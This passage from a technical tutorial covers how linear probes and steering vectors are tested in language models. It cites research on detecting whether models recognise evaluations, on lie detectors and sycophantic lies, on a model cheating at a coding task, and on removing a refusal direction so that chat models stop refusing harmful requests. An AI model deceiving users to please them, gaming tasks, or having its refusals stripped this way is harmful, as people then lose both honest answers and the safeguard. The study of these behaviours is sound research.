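The simplest check is to train two classifiers without the language model, one on word counts and one on text length, and test them on the same texts as the probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this for 400 prompts that several studies had used to measure whether models recognise a test. Word counts gave an AUROC of 0.993 and length gave 0.595. The words that separated the two classes were ordinary ones, such as "choice" and "would" in one class and "write" and "message" in the other. Word counts also gave 0.993 on a set of harmful and harmless requests common in studies of refusal. A probe that scores 0.99 on such data may therefore have learned differences in wording rather than the concept.

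The remedy is to vary the suspect feature independently of the concept. Evaluations tend to look like exam questions, and ordinary requests like chat. Devbunova therefore collected four kinds of prompts, one for each combination of purpose and format, and matched the lengths of the exam questions and the ordinary chat. Two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified the prompts, and the table shows how many of each kind they labelled as evaluations.

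| Training data | Exam-style evaluation | Conversational evaluation | Ordinary chat | Chat rewritten as exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style evaluation against ordinary chat | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the exam format. Training a second probe on all four kinds of prompt removed nearly all the errors, and Devbunova takes this as evidence that the second probe had learned the context itself. That conclusion seems too strong, because the second probe was tested on new prompts from the same sources it had trained on and may have learned to recognise those sources. The conversational evaluations were also only a rough approximation, since they were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. Prompts from a source not used in training would be a better test.

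Word counts can expose a probe that relies on surface features, but a probe for truth may also respond to another concept that usually accompanies truth, which is harder to detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built datasets that separate truth from three such concepts. In the dataset for obedience, one instruction is to give a sum in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, is in round brackets and the wrong answer, 11, is in square ones. A truth probe should score the 13 higher, while a probe that responds to obedience will score the 11 higher. The other two datasets separate truth from how likely the model was to produce an answer and from what a fictional character believes. Eight published probes for truth or deception, run on models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, each failed at least one of the three tests. A ninth, whose training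 data included correct answers that broke instructions, passed all three.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe might also learn the task from its training labels, relying little on what the model represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict it. Random labels have no connection to grammar or meaning, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising. The score on the real task minus the score on the control task is the probe's selectivity. Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%. Its selectivity is 5 points, and memorisation could account for most of its success. A linear probe that scored 95% and 70% would have a selectivity of 25 points, making it better evidence that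 the model represents parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy.

Memorised labels are less of a worry when the probe classifies whole texts, because the held-out texts do not appear in the training set. Shuffling the labels should bring the held-out AUROC to about 0.5. If it stays higher, information has probably leaked from the training texts into the test set.

A difference in means computed on a separate contrast does not use the test labels, so it cannot memorise them. The search for the best layer can still inflate its score. Noël examined published vectors for recognising a test, each an average of differences between paired prompts, and flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging, which left the scrambled vectors with no information about testing. Noël then picked their best layer by the published rule, which also counted a reversed ordering as a success. The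 scrambled vectors' lead over chance was 70% to 116% of the published vectors' lead. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published vector scored 0.190 above 0.5, while the scrambled ones averaged 0.203 or 0.220 above it, depending on how the prompts were laid out. The fair comparison for a score from the best of thirty layers is therefore a scrambled vector's best score across the same thirty layers.

### From plain facts to sycophancy

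In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a probe that works on one dataset and fails on another. They trained logistic probes on true and false statements about facts, definitions, logic and fiction, about 1,200 of each kind. In Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out statements of its own kind and also worked well on the other kinds.

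The second dataset contained sycophantic lies. The model first answered a multiple-choice science question on its own. A user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer then asked it the same question. A reply counted as a lie if the model switched from its first answer to the user's, and as honest if the user favoured the model's first answer and the model repeated it. On these replies, probes trained on the plain statements had an AUROC of 0.62 in the 70-billion model and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. By the bell-curve formula, the gap in the larger model shrank from more than 2.3 standard deviations to about 0.4.

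The statement probe would miss most of these lies if it were used as a general lie detector. But the activations did contain the information needed to detect them, because a probe trained on sycophantic replies separated held-out ones almost perfectly. A probe trained on all the datasets together also did well on each of them, but this doesn't establish a single truth direction. If plain falsehoods separate along one direction and sycophantic lies along another, the sum of the two can separate both. Ying and colleagues raise this explanation themselves.

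It is also doubtful that the two datasets share a concept, since one labels whether a statement is true and the other whether the model abandoned its answer to please someone. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, also affects the result. In the base versions of both Llama models, the same transfer gave 0.74. In two Qwen models, the corresponding difference between base and assistant versions appeared only with stronger regularisation, so the finding can depend on a routine probe setting.

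An AUROC well below 0.5 is a different kind of failure. In a third dataset, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements broke the instruction and counted as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means its scores were related to truth but with the sign reversed.

Training a new probe on the second dataset is the quickest way to narrow down why performance fell. For sycophancy, the new probe succeeded, so the old direction was at fault. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that new probes also did worse. They altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or machine translation, then trained and tested new probes on the altered texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from at least 0.96 as the texts became less like ordinary writing. A mismatch between training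 and test texts can't explain this decline, so truth had become harder to read from the activations, although heavy typos and bad translations may also have garbled some of the statements.

### Readable but unused

A probe can pass all these tests and still detect something the model doesn't use in its answers. Laubrock asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes detected the truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not depend on it, a problem that post-training fixed.

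To test for use, one can remove the direction and watch the behaviour, an approach that Yanai Elazar and colleagues called amnesic probing in 2021. With $\hat w$ as the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the removal is

$$h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w.$$

After the researcher removes a probe's direction, that probe gives every text the same score. A newly trained probe may still tell the texts apart, because the information often lies along several directions. Ying and colleagues extracted five perpendicular directions in Llama-3.3-70B, each of which distinguished truth from falsehood across their datasets. The researcher therefore has to keep training new probes and removing their directions until new probes do no better than chance. Because any large removal can damage the model, the researcher then has to compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

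Researchers have run many such tests on small models. Elazar and colleagues used BERT, an early language model with well under a billion parameters. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues took the difference between chat models' mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, then removed that direction from the models, which had about 2 billion parameters and up. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests, so the direction did affect their behaviour.

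*Emotion steering moves cheat* found no clear effect from removing a trained probe's direction. The post deserves little weight because the forum LessWrong rejected it under its rule against text written with language models. The experimenter gave Gemma 2 2B an impossible coding task with a forbidden shortcut, trained probes to predict cheating from the activations, and subtracted a probe's direction at every token while the model wrote new replies. In five of six comparisons, the cheating rate changed by ten percentage points or less. Each condition had only 30 to 50 replies, so a single comparison could have missed an effect of 20 points. Other directions may also have carried the same information.

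Without a convincing removal test, even an excellent probe supports only the claim that the concept can be read from activations at that layer, on texts like those tested. It remains unknown whether the model uses the concept.

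## Steering with a vector and measuring what changes

A probe reads activations without changing them. To test how a direction affects the model's behaviour, a researcher adds the concept vector to the activations while the model runs, then compares the output with that of an unsteered run. The addition takes a few lines of code, but choosing how strongly to add the vector is harder, as is finding a score that separates the effect of the concept from the effect of disturbing the model.

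### The procedure

1. Divide the concept vector by its length, which gives a vector $\hat v$ of length 1.
2. Measure the average activation length $\bar n_\ell$ at the chosen layer on ordinary text. In many models the first token's activation is far longer than the rest, so leave it out.
3. Choose a strength $s$ and the tokens to steer. At each of those tokens, replace the activation $h$ with $h' = h + s\,\bar n_\ell\,\hat v$.
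4. Generate answers to the same prompts with and without the push, using the same sampling settings.
5. Score both sets of answers.

Suppose activations at the chosen layer have an average length of 60 and the strength is 0.25. The push then has a length of 15. If the original difference in means had a length of 6, the push adds it 2.5 times. When the push is at right angles to a token's activation, that activation grows only from 60 to about 62, but its direction turns by 14 degrees. The turn matters more than the growth because attention and the feed-forward network each rescale the activation to a standard length before using it. After rescaling, the original activation keeps 97% of its size at a strength of 0.25, 89% at 0.5 and 71% at 1, so a strong push weakens the model's information about the text.

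Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, found that the typical activation length in Llama 3.1 8B grows roughly in line with the layer number. Adding a steering vector of length 8 is a change of about half the typical activation length at layer 15 and about a quarter at layer 30. Most researchers start with the middle layers, though some methods can predict a good layer in advance.

Researchers usually steer every token in the prompt and the reply. But in most of the models tested in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) steered only the last few words of the prompt, because steering the reply as well made it unintelligible. In Gemma 3 27B, steering the prompt alone had no effect on neutral requests, so they steered the reply too.

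Louapre's experiment shows how narrow the useful range of steering strengths can be. Louapre tried to make Llama 3.1 8B mention the Eiffel Tower by steering it with a matching feature from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15. Strengths below 5 changed almost nothing. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the tower more often, but its answers became less relevant and less fluent. Above 10, it repeated single letters. The best strength was 8.5, a little over half the typical activation length.

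The right strength also depended on the prompt, so no single strength will suit every prompt. At a strength of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but at 11 it wrote gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

### Three kinds of score

For free text, the common score is the one that Scherbakov and colleagues used, the harmonic mean of a judge's 0-to-2 ratings for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the request ($r$) and fluency ($f$):

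$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

with $H = 0$ if any rating is zero. An unsteered answer that never touches on the concept gets 0, 2 and 2. Its ordinary average is 1.33, which would beat many steered answers, but its harmonic mean is 0.

With these ratings, $H$ can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an answer with no zeros scores at least 1. Louapre's steered model averaged 0.44 over 400 prompts, so at least 56% of its answers must have scored 0 on at least one of the three ratings. The separate averages of 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency don't show this.

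Judges have their own biases. Bas and Novak (2025) caution in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that a judge may reward a caricature of a trait over a subtle expression of it. Simple counts are a useful supplement to judges. In Louapre's data, the share of repeated three-word sequences had a correlation of −0.9 with both relevance and fluency, so researchers can use it to rule out excessive steering strengths before paying for a judge.

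For multiple-choice questions, the researcher can skip the judge and compare the probabilities of two answers:

$$m = \log\frac{p(y^+)}{p(y^-)}.$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that fits the concept and $y^-$ the one that does not. The effect of steering is the change in $m$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, to test preference for immediate reward. If a model gives the immediate option a probability of 20%, and steering raises $m$ by 1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.7 and the probability rises to about 40%. The model would still usually choose the delayed option, so counting its choices might miss the shift. But $m$ covers only a single token, and a model that favours option B more than before may write no differently in open conversation. Models also tend to prefer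 certain answer letters, so the matching answer should be A as often as B.

A third kind of score comes from tasks that never mention the concept. To test a fear vector, one might offer the model a choice between a guaranteed $50 and a coin toss for $120. Neither option mentions fear, so a vector that only promotes words such as "afraid" would not obviously change the choice. If the model chooses the guaranteed money more often, the vector has probably affected more than vocabulary. The researcher should write down the expected direction beforehand, since almost any change is easy to explain afterwards. Even if the prediction is correct, the vector may represent something other than fear, such as pessimism, which could have the same effect.

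### Controls

Any sufficiently strong push changes a model's output, so an effect counts as evidence about a concept only if other pushes do not produce it. To compare pushes fairly, one needs a measure of how much each disturbs the model in general. The side effect is the average KL divergence between the model's predictions on unrelated text without and with steering:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_t(w)\,\log\frac{p_t(w)}{p'_t(w)}.$$

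Here $p_t(w)$ is the unsteered probability of token $w$ at position $t$, and $p'_t(w)$ is the steered probability. If steering changes nothing, $D$ is zero.

**Random vectors.** The researcher draws a few dozen random directions and adjusts the strength of each until its side effect is as large as the concept vector's. Matching their lengths isn't enough, because the model may be much more sensitive in some directions than in others, and a random vector that barely affects the model is a weak comparison. If the random vectors raise the fear score as much as the fear vector does, the increase reflects general disturbance to the model rather than fear.

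**Subtracting the vector** should lower the score. If adding and subtracting it both raise the score, its direction can't be the explanation. This control needs a task where the unsteered score is somewhere in the middle, because subtracting a vector can't reduce mentions of the Eiffel Tower, for example, if the model never mentions it unprompted.

Vectors for unrelated concepts such as cooking or geometry, matched to the original vector for side effects, show whether any meaningful direction would produce the same change. Vectors for related concepts are a harder test. If a fear vector changes caution no more than vectors for sadness and disgust do, it may represent unpleasantness in general.

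As with the choice of layer for a probe, the search over strengths should be the same for every control as for the concept vector, and it should use different prompts from the comparison.

### AXBENCH and the comparison with prompting

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues used the three-part judge score to compare about a dozen ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and tested two layers in each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them containing the concept. For each concept, the models answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths, with a limit of 128 tokens per answer. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to measure the result. For the prompting baseline, which had no strength to choose, a language model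 wrote a prompt for each concept and the researchers placed it before the instruction.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder entry | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

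Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector to both detect a concept and steer toward it. It came close to prompting in the smaller model. Difference in means did better than the sparse autoencoder but fell far short of prompting. Because the score is a harmonic mean, at most 24% of the answers steered with difference in means could have scored above zero. Prompting improved considerably in the larger model, but steering did not. Linear probes were among the best detectors in the same study, but steering with their weights scored only 0.098 on average.

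Bad labels may partly explain the sparse autoencoder's poor result. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to be narrow, token-level descriptions. They also tried the entry that best separated the training texts instead of the labelled one, but this scored slightly lower, at 0.157.

The result may also understate how well difference in means can steer. GPT-4o mini generated the texts containing the concept, while the Gemma model under test generated the texts without it, so every difference in means includes the difference between the two models' styles. The texts without the concept also mixed prose, code and mathematics, while those with it came from a single genre. Better-matched texts might well produce a vector that steers better. Scherbakov and colleagues used matched stories and obtained an average of 1.18 on a similar score in Gemma 2 9B. However, their prompts were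 specific to each pair of concepts, while AXBENCH used general instructions, where mentioning the concept is often a digression.

Later work has narrowed AXBENCH's conclusion more than it has overturned it. Louapre tested only one concept, the Eiffel Tower, in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with a carefully chosen entry reached 0.44, still below the 1.67 for a system prompt that required a reference to the tower. It helped to clamp the direction, which means setting its amount to a fixed value instead of adding to whatever is there. Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective in Gemma. Lowering the sampling temperature and penalizing repeated tokens also helped. Steering eight entries across four layers at once added little.

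Bas and Novak found that whether steering beats prompting depends on the type of behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B vectors for 50 behaviours, and a judge rated each trait from 0 to 100. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting the same model, and 71.3 against 69.4 on undesirable behaviours such as deception. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4 against 89.1. A vector can change how a model talks, but it probably can't supply the facts of a person's life. Averaged over all behaviours, relevance was 44.0 with steering and around 80 with prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.

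Prompting is therefore usually the better way to make a small model express a concept. Steering is still useful for studying concept vectors, because a successful prompt provides no evidence about any particular direction.

### Which concepts steer reliably

Steering that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, each from 250 multiple-choice questions, and tested them on 500 others. Each training pair contained the same question twice, once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the answer that didn't. Steering shifted answers the right way on average, but the wrong way for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

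Braun and colleagues tried seven formats for the training prompts, with and without instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly better than the others. Behaviours that steered poorly with one format also tended to steer poorly with the rest, so the cause of poor steering seems to lie in how the model represents the behaviour, or in the questions used to define it.

Agreement among the training pairs was a better guide. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in activations within pair $i$, and let $v$ be the average of these differences. The agreement is then

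$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i, v).$$

When $A$ is high, nearly every pair differs in the same direction, so adding $v$ to a new question resembles the change from one answer to the other. When $A$ is low, $v$ is a compromise between differences that point in many directions, so it may suit few of the questions. Among the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to have larger average effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction.

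Part of this relation may come from the size of the push. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its original length. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length $L$, then

$$\lVert v \rVert = L\,A,$$

so a behaviour with higher agreement automatically gets a longer vector. The thesis also reports that the most steerable behaviours had larger differences to begin with. They therefore received a harder push, which could explain some of their larger average effects. A harder push would not so easily explain why fewer questions moved the wrong way, which makes that result the stronger evidence for agreement.

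A second measure also predicted success. The researchers projected the activations for both kinds of answer onto $v$ and divided the gap between the two averages by the spread:

$$d' = \frac{\lvert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rvert}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}.$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the projections, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. The same ratio determines a probe's AUROC when the scores follow a bell curve.

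Bas and Novak's results seem to contradict this. Across their 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score, so it accounted for 0.2% of the variation in steering success ($R^2 = 0.002$). With 50 behaviours, the data are compatible with a true correlation between about −0.3 and 0.25, so a weak relation is possible but a strong one is very unlikely.

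The two findings are compatible because the measures differ. Bas and Novak describe theirs both as a difference in average activations and as a difference in average trait scores. Either way, it is a raw gap, not divided by the spread. Suppose one behaviour has a gap of 10 and a spread of 20, and another has a gap of 4 and a spread of 2. The first has the larger gap, but its $d'$ is only 0.5, while the second has a $d'$ of 2 and much less overlap. A raw gap is also a poor measure of agreement. By the formula for $\lVert v \rVert$, an average difference of length 5 could come from pairs that differ by 5.6 and mostly agree ($A = 0.9$), or from pairs that differ by 25 and mostly do not ($A = 0.2$).

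Braun and colleagues measured how much steering changed each answer, whereas Bas and Novak used the trait score itself. That score includes whatever the model would have expressed without steering, so a naturally agreeable model can score high on agreeableness even with a useless vector. In Bas and Novak's experiments, trait expression rose and then fell as steering strength increased, so an average that includes excessive strengths would understate how well a vector works at moderate ones.

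Nobody has yet computed agreement and $d'$ for those 50 behaviours, which would be the direct test. Agreement is still worth calculating before steering, because it needs only the activations used to build the vector. A low value is a reason to check the results prompt by prompt.

In very small models, a vector that separates scenes correctly may also steer poorly. An amateur experimenter computed a fear vector in GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, from pairs of scenes such as the edge of a rooftop and the edge of a meadow. The vector separated held-out scenes at every layer. The experimenter then used it to steer a single prompt about having read a roommate's private messages. Adding the vector at low strength turned the continuation into a story of romantic betrayal. Doubling the strength made the model repeat a phrase about being confused, and increasing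 it further made the model repeat one about being angry. When the experimenter subtracted the vector instead, the text broke down immediately.

The model lost coherence before showing a clear effect of fear, which may mean that the smallest models are too fragile to steer. But the experiment used only one prompt and no random vectors for comparison, and GPT-2 often repeats itself even without steering. The result therefore supports little more than testing fluency early in a model of this size.

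### Asking the model to name the concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a different test in 2025. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its activations, adds a concept vector in half the trials, and asks whether the model detects a thought and what it is about. The researcher then scores detection (whether the model reports an injection) and identification (whether it names the right concept) separately.

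*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applied the test to Gemma 3 27B with 500 vectors, each computed from a single word. The model reported an injection on 38% of the trials that had one and on none of the control trials. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. When it detected an injection, it named the right concept about half to two-thirds of the time.

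To measure identification alone, the researchers started the model's answer with a confirmation that a thought had been injected, so the model only had to name the subject. It named the right one 57.7% of the time in a sample of 100 concepts. Detection and identification seem to depend on largely different parts of the network. When the researchers took a set of internal features that promote the answer "No" and reset them to their values without injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but identification fell only to 46.2%.

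Identification is the more useful score for checking a concept vector. Adding a "bread" vector in a late layer makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model can name the concept without examining its own state. A correct name therefore shows that the vector pushes toward that concept's word rather than a neighbouring concept's, but not that it carries much beyond the word. The check also needs a baseline, because models guess some concepts more often than others. With no injection, labelling a trial as number 30 reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples.

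Whether a model reports an injected vector is a poor check on that vector, because the report depends heavily on what the model has learned to say about itself. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the post-trained version, at half the usual strength, removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%, although the concept vectors were equally strong before and after the removal. A vector can also affect a model that denies noticing it. After an injection of "mirrors", the model said it noticed nothing but remarked on how apt its thoughts about self-perception were.

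Detection can also fail the reversed-vector control. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in one direction and then the other. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported a detection in both directions. In those cases, it was responding to something the two opposite injections had in common.

Singh and colleagues tested whether detection is specific to changes in the activations. They added a third kind of trial, which left the activations unchanged but used a prompt urging the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original test, but they often reported these trials as injections too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be noticing that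 something is unusual, without any ability to inspect their own states. This seems right for detection as usually tested. It matters less when identification is used to check a vector, because that check doesn't assume introspection. They also cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that models often notice an injection but name the wrong concept, falling back on common words.

Most of this evidence comes from models much larger than the small ones covered here. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, but it tests them only on detection, which it estimates from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

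Other researchers have tried a version with worked examples on five open models, from Olmo 3 7B to Qwen3-32B. Each prompt contained several injections with the right answers, then a new one for the model to classify. Given enough examples, all five did better than chance at classifying the injection's layer as early, middle or late, even for concepts absent from the examples. Qwen3-8B also learned to sort injections into low, medium and high strength, though unevenly. Only the two strongest models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, could extend the labels to layers and strengths missing from the examples.

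Layer and strength are properties of the disturbance, so these tasks do not test whether the model can recognise the concept. Another task tested this without asking the model to name the concept. The model had to add two numbers and double the result only if one particular emotion had been injected, ignoring injections of other concepts. A vector that only makes the word "anger" more likely does not directly help with this sum. Qwen3-8B improved with more examples, but Olmo 3 7B stayed near its starting level. In a harder version, the model had to summarise a requested amendment to the US constitution, or the next amendment if the emotion had been injected. Only Gemma 4 31B stayed clearly above the baseline.

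## Why the best probe is not the best steering vector

In AXBENCH, linear probes detected concepts well, but their weights worked much worse as steering vectors than the difference in means did. Much of this gap arises because a good probe has to be insensitive to variation unrelated to the concept, and the direction that best achieves this is usually not the direction in which the concept shifts the activations.

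### Reading discounts the noisy directions

A probe separates two classes well when the gap between their average scores is large compared with the spread inside each class. Let $v$ be the difference in means and $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much texts of the same class vary in each entry of the activation and how the entries vary together. Scores along a direction $w$ then have a gap of $w \cdot v$ and a variance of $w^\top \Sigma w$, so their separation is

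$$d' = \frac{w \cdot v}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}.$$

The direction that maximises this ratio is the Fisher discriminant, after the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

Suppose an activation has only two entries, which vary independently. The concept raises each by 1 on average, so the difference in means is $v = (1, 1)$. Among texts of the same class, the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. Dividing each entry of $v$ by its variance gives the discriminant, $(0.25, 4)$, which weights the second entry 16 times as heavily as the first. Its cosine with $v$ is 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees.

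Scores along the two vectors happen to have the same spread, 2.06. The gap between the classes is 2 along the difference in means and 4.25 along the discriminant. Dividing by the spread gives $d'$ values of 0.97 and 2.06, respectively, which the bell-curve formula converts to AUROCs of about 0.75 and 0.93. The first entry carries as much of the concept as the second, but it is so noisy that a probe does better by mostly ignoring it.

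### Pushing follows the difference in means

Both entries have to rise by 1 to move a typical text without the concept to the position of a typical text with it. A push of the same length along the discriminant raises the first entry by 0.09 and the second by 1.41. The second entry ends up 0.8 standard deviations above the average for texts with the concept, while any later computation that depends on the first entry receives almost the same value as before.

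How much this matters depends on how the later layers read the concept, which researchers rarely know. EleutherAI proved that the difference in means, $v$, is the safest choice in that situation. Suppose the model reads the concept with a linear rule $\beta$, and we know only that the rule predicts the labels better than a constant guess. Then $\beta \cdot v > 0$, so a push along $v$ always raises the rule's score. A push in any other direction would lower the score of at least one such rule. In the two-entry example, the rule $\beta = (2, -1)$ scores concept texts 1 higher on average than other texts. Adding $(1, 1)$ raises that score by 1, but adding $(0.25, 4)$ lowers it by 3.5.

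This guarantee covers the worst case, and real models may be far from it. If $\beta$ is known, the best push of a given length is along $\beta$, so a model that reads the concept with the discriminant would respond best to a push along the discriminant. The proof also limits only the length of the push, not its side effect.

*Representation Surgery* (2024) derives the same vector differently. It considers edits that multiply an activation by a matrix and add a vector. Of the edits that give one class the other's average, adding the difference in means changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. Matching the averages may not be enough, however. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that adding a vector is the optimal way to turn one bell-shaped cloud of activations into another only if the two have the same covariance. If honest texts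 vary much more than deceptive ones, the best map also has to stretch the cloud, which no single steering vector can do.

### Turning probe weights into an activation pattern

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. Anyone who read these weights as a map would conclude that both sensors carry the signal equally strongly. In another of the paper's examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel that doesn't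 differ between the classes as to the one that does.

They therefore distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from an activation pattern, which describes how the signal shows up in the measurements. A probe's weights are a filter. For a single probe, the conversion is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot h)},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between that entry of the activation and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. In the heartbeat example, the second sensor is uncorrelated with the extracted signal, so its entry in the pattern is zero.

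Applied to the Fisher discriminant, the conversion gives back the difference in means. If a share $\pi$ of the texts has the concept, then $\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,v v^\top$, and

$$\Sigma_h \Sigma^{-1} v = \bigl(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v\bigr)\, v.$$

The factor in brackets is just a number. In the two-entry example with classes of equal size, multiplying $(0.25, 4)$ by $\Sigma_h$ gives $(2.06, 2.06)$, which is parallel to $(1, 1)$.

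The conversion is useful when someone has published a probe's weights without the labelled texts, since it needs only activations from similar texts. It can't correct a probe that has learned the wrong feature. For example, if the probe detects length, the pattern will show how length appears in the activations.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters (a concept classifier's weights) with patterns in image classifiers. They inserted concepts into the images themselves, for instance by adding a timestamp to some skin photographs, and recorded how the activations changed. At every layer of one network and on all three of their controlled datasets, the pattern was closer to this change than the filter was, while the filter separated the images better. For two classes, their pattern reduces to the difference in means, which gave it an advantage because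 the test defined the true direction as a shift in activations. The result shows that the filter does not capture that shift well, but it does not show which vector would steer better.

Pahde and colleagues also show that classifier weights can change with regularisation strength and the random seed, particularly when there are few examples.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from the step-by-step reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether copying an activation into a run that answers directly would produce the right answer. They built their steering directions from class averages instead of probe weights because the weights did not point along the difference between the classes, a problem Haufe and colleagues had warned about.

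### Probes and displacements are different kinds of object

When units change, steering vectors behave like a distance and probes like a slope. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies a distance by 100, so 3 metres becomes 300 centimetres, but it divides a slope by 100, so 5 degrees per metre becomes 0.05 degrees per centimetre.

Suppose we describe the same activations in new coordinates, $h' = A h$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. A steering vector is a displacement between two activations, so it changes in the same way as they do. A probe has to give every text the same score as before, which requires $w' \cdot h' = w \cdot h$. The two laws are therefore

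$$v' = A\,v, \qquad w' = (A^{-1})^\top w.$$

Under a rotation, the inverse transpose of $A$ is $A$ itself, so both vectors change in the same way. Under stretching, they change differently. In the two-entry example, halving the first entry and doubling the second makes both within-class variances equal to 1. The difference in means and the discriminant both become $(0.5, 2)$, so their cosine rises from 0.75 to 1, although the texts and the model's behaviour are the same. The dot product $w \cdot v$ is 4.25 in both coordinate systems. How far a push moves a probe's score therefore depends only on the probe and the push, while the angle between them also depends on the coordinates.

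In Qwen3-8B, a probe and a steering vector are both lists of 4,096 numbers, so a program will accept either in place of the other without an error. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates, except the useless rule that turns every probe into zero. Converting them requires a choice of how to measure lengths and angles. Adding a probe's weights directly to the activations implicitly measures them in the model's own coordinates, while Haufe and colleagues' conversion uses the covariance of the data. This choice also affects any cosine between concept vectors. Because probes and steering vectors transform differently when coordinates change, the distinction also matters when carrying vectors from one model to another.

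### One family of directions, tested both ways

Most comparisons test only a trained probe and a difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also tested the directions between them, in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used the regularised family

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v,$$

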